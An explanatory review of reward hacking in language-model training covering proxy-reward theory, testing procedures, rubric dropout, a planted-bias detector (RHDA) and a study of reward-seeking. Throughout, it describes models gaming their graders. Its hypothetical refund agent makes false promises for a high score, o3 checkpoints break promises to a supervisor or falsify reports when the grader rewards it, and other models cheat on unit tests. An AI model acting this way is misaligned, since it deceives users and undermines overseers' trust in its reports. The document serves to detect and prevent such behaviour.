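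A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* on a set of policies if switching from some policy π in the set to another policy π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Rewards can be unhackable for two uninteresting reasons. A *trivial* reward gives every policy in the set the same total, so there is nothing to learn from it. *Equivalent* rewards put all the policies in the same order, so the proxy is as good as the real thing. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, there is often nothing in between:

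**If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it.**

Roughly, a set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. The set of all policies meets this condition. So does the set of all policies whose total reward is within a fixed distance of the best possible, so considering only good policies doesn't help.

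An example with the refund agent shows why probabilities matter:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always offers a permitted remedy | 1 | 1 |
| Always repeats the 14-day limit | 0.4 | 0 |
| Always makes a false promise | 0 | 0 |
| Offers a remedy 20% of the time, otherwise makes a false promise | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If only the top three policies are possible, the proxy is safe. It gives the two worse ones the same score, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. The mixed policy breaks this guarantee because it scores higher on the proxy than repeating the limit does but is actually worse. A language model gives every reply a probability, so training moves through mixtures like this one.

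Safe but imperfect proxies do exist for finite sets of policies, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows in a corrected version of this second theorem. For any reward and any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one straight line, there is another non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it. A policy's *visit counts* record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The condition excludes sets of two policies, since two points always lie on a line. If the true reward ranks one of the two policies above the other, a non-trivial proxy can only keep that order or reverse it.

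Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for only the attic is unsafe because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. Similarly, whether leaving criteria out of a rubric does harm depends on how much the missing criteria matter together.

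The theorem depends on the set of policies, not on the number of actions, so it doesn't explain why text is harder than chess. A chess program that gives each of 20 opening moves a probability also has an open set of policies to choose from, and a reward for capturing pieces would be hackable. Chess programs avoid this problem by using the true reward, which the rules of chess define. The theorem may not even apply to text. A network with a few billion adjustable numbers can't produce every possible way of dividing probability among 10^250 replies, so the policies it can reach contain no open set. The theorem then doesn't rule out a safe proxy, but it doesn't show how to find one either.

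A hackable reward also may never lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts pairs of policies that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same criticism and proposes a different definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how much hackability depends on the set of policies considered. Its repaired proxy is unhackable on a set of just two, the reference model and the best policy under that proxy. Comparing those two is closer to what the shop needs to know, which is whether the trained agent is better than the one it started with.

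### Why a small average error is not enough

A designer who checks only that a reward model is accurate on average can miss a rare error that optimisation makes common. Suppose that 9,999 of every 10,000 replies from the base model have a true quality of 0.8 and a score of 0.8. The remaining reply is a false promise with a true quality of 0 and a score of 1. The average error is only 0.0001, but a policy that maximises the score makes the false promise every time.

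A KL penalty prevents this only if it is strong enough. For the ideal policy at different strengths β:

| β | Replies that are false promises | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07% | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 1.5% | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | 69% | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The average error is an average over the base model's replies, but training changes which replies the model writes. A random test of 1,000 replies would probably miss the problem here, since it has only about a 10% chance of including the false promise.

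### A testing procedure

Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. A designer can start testing much earlier, beginning with the cheapest checks:

1. Write some replies that are clearly good, clearly bad or just odd. Rank them by hand and check that the reward gives the same ranking.
2. Sample thousands of replies from the untrained model and read the ones with the highest scores.
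3. Train for a short time and save the model at regular checkpoints.
4. At each checkpoint, score the same replies with the training reward and with an independent measure.
5. If the training score rises while the independent score falls, stop. Find out what the model has learned, repair the reward and retrain from an earlier checkpoint.

For the refund agent, the odd replies in step 1 could include an empty message, a reply five times the normal length and a reply in which the agent praises its own answer. The designer should also include pairs that differ only in the agent's tool calls, such as "I've issued your refund" with and without a refund in the shop's records. A scorer that gives both the same mark can't detect the lie. This check takes little effort, but it covers only failures that somebody has thought of.

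Step 2 can find failures that nobody thought of, because picking the highest scores from a large sample is a mild form of optimisation. In the example above, a sample of 30,000 replies has a 95% chance of including the false promise, which would appear at the top of the list. But the sample would almost certainly miss a bad reply that the base model writes once in a billion attempts. Training might still reach that reply through small changes that each raise the score.

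The independent measure in step 4 could be a stronger judge, a panel of people or the shop's complaint records. It must stay out of the training reward, or the model will learn to exploit it too. Using it to choose the best checkpoint also optimises for it, though weakly, so the final test should use new prompts and preferably a different judge.

### Comparing two judges during training

*Rubric Dropout* applies this comparison to models trained with GRPO on medical and science rubrics. Every 20 updates, the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) grade the same answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every training answer.

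With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, both judges' scores on the medical questions rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen more than 21 points from its peak by update 600. The training reward did not reflect these declines, averaging 98% on the medical prompts and 95% on the science prompts over the last 200 updates.

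The curves' opposite directions matter more than the gap between them, because if the stronger judge were just stricter by a fixed amount, its curve would be lower but have the same shape. The test can't rule out that this judge became harsher as the style of the answers changed. On the science questions, every late answer also reached the length limit, so part of the fall may come from unfinished answers.

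*Rubric Dropout* also tests a remedy, which is to vary the criteria. At each update, it leaves out a random share of each prompt's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, and computes the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, s_k is 1 if the answer meets it, and m_k is 1 if this update uses the criterion. All answers to a prompt share the same criteria because GRPO compares them with one another. A trick that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the reward when that criterion is left out.

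Suppose one answer beats its rivals on a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another beats them on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being kept, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Broad quality therefore gives training a steadier signal than a single trick does. The paper offers this reasoning as an intuition, not as an established explanation of its results.

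These are the stronger judge's scores for the eight-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| | No dropout | 30% left out | 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, best checkpoint | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medical, average of updates 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, best checkpoint | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, average of updates 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On the science questions, the best checkpoint without dropout scored ten points higher than the late checkpoints with it. Stopping training at the right time therefore helps more than dropout, though a designer can do both.

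The medical gains may be partly chance, because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Only the four-billion-parameter model on the medical questions, with 50% of the criteria left out, was run twice. One run averaged 26.2% late in training and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% with all the criteria kept. The paper's largest medical gain, three points, comes from the better run. The science gains at eight billion parameters are large enough to be more convincing.

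Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. The paper's *block dropout* groups similar criteria and removes them together. This raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, again mostly in single runs.

A team that used 50% dropout on its reward criteria would ignore honesty in half of its updates. It should include the honesty criterion in every update, which the paper suggests but doesn't test.

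### Planting a bias to see whether a detector finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when hacking begins, so it is hard to tell whether a detector works. Wang, Hao and colleagues solve this by planting the flaw themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a known bias to the judge:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

J_clean is an ordinary judge's rubric score, and b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features are particular words, good wishes, self-praise and a fixed format. The model trains on the total, while the researchers can see both parts.

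Wang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each of the four biases on two sets of tasks, one that involved following detailed instructions and one that involved answering HealthBench's medical questions. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. They dated the start of hacking to the first update at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had both passed their thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result.

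After training on medical questions with a judge that rewarded self-praise, the model scored 36.1% on HealthBench, compared with 42.8% before training and 47.4% after training with the clean judge. A test can miss this kind of decline if it shares the training judge's weaknesses. On Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as its judge, the self-praising model from the instruction tasks scored 10.5%, compared with 8.5% for the model trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the learned habits score well with that judge.

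They also built a detector called RHDA, a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not to the bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how often it appears and narrows down when it began. For comparison, a simpler monitor reads three answers, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced checkpoints and judges each checkpoint separately. The table shows the update at which hacking began and the two detectors' estimates:

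| Tasks and planted bias | Odds ratio | Start of hacking | RHDA | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Medical, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Medical, good wishes | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 169 |

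The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 updates. A value of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones. Hacking tended to start sooner when the ratio was higher, probably because training reinforces whatever good answers contain. Six runs are too few to be sure of this. But if the refund agent's good replies already include apologies, a judge that overrates apologies could lead to hacking early in training.

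RHDA found the hacking in all six runs, for about five cents per run. Its largest error was on the format bias, which took hold so gradually that the 12 thresholds gave dates from 301 to 443. These results are promising, but all six runs contained hacking, so they can't be used to estimate how often RHDA would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. RHDA also dated the hacking from complete logs after training had ended, which is easier than noticing it as it begins, when there are no later answers to compare.

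The planted biases also leave obvious traces, such as repeated use of the word "empower". A false promise in ordinary, varied language would be harder to spot, especially if the logs leave out the agent's tool calls.

People can use the same search strategy by hand. They pick a suspected shortcut, count how often it appears at widely spaced checkpoints, and then look closely at the period when it becomes common. Looking only at the beginning and end is not enough. In one exploratory trial, a detector that looked only there dated the start of hacking to update 631 instead of 116.

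### Does the model side with its grader?

A model can pass these tests only because it has learned to work out what its grader rewards, and it may then behave differently when it expects another grader or none. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency *reward-seeking*. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model can behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards the right things.

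Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is an unreliable test, since the model may recognise it as one. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead change what the model believes through further training:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another party wants the opposite. The other party might be the users or the company's leadership.
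2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behaviour.

If f is the behaviour, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

and in each case the other party wants the reverse of what the grader wants. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The conflict is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing, and change its behaviour to please them.

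Højmark and colleagues applied the test to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
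|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the late checkpoint learned anything from the documents, it broke its promise at a rate close to 87%. After learning that the grader rewarded honesty, it almost stopped doing so, even though leadership now wanted the task finished. The results were similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

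The tendency also appeared in harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party, either users, leadership or the grader. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The method also picked out two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on unit tests. On one choice of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points before training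 to cheat to 86 afterwards for one model, and from 2 to 15 for the other.

A large gap is good evidence that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader. A small gap is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may not have absorbed the documents or may not recall them during the task. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before they got reliable results. The increase during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks.

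The shop could use the test on its refund agent. One copy would learn that the grader rewards closed complaints while managers want honesty, and the other would learn that the grader rewards honesty while managers want closed complaints. If the first copy made false promises much more often, the shop would know that the agent's honesty depended on the grader. The test wouldn't show whether the shop's actual reward was accurate, so the shop would still need to compare that reward with an independent measure.

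Training on more varied tasks might make reward-seeking more likely, a hypothesis that *Physics of RL* bases on a toy mathematical model. Suppose training spreads 1,000 updates evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 100 chances to be reinforced, while working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced in all 1,000 updates. With 100 kinds of task, the trick has only ten chances, but reward-seeking still has 1,000.

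In the toy model, reward-seeking can dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the tasks must be. Højmark and colleagues did not change the variety of tasks in their experiments, so they did not test this prediction. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model for the same number of updates, one on a few kinds of task and the other on many, and comparing their gaps.
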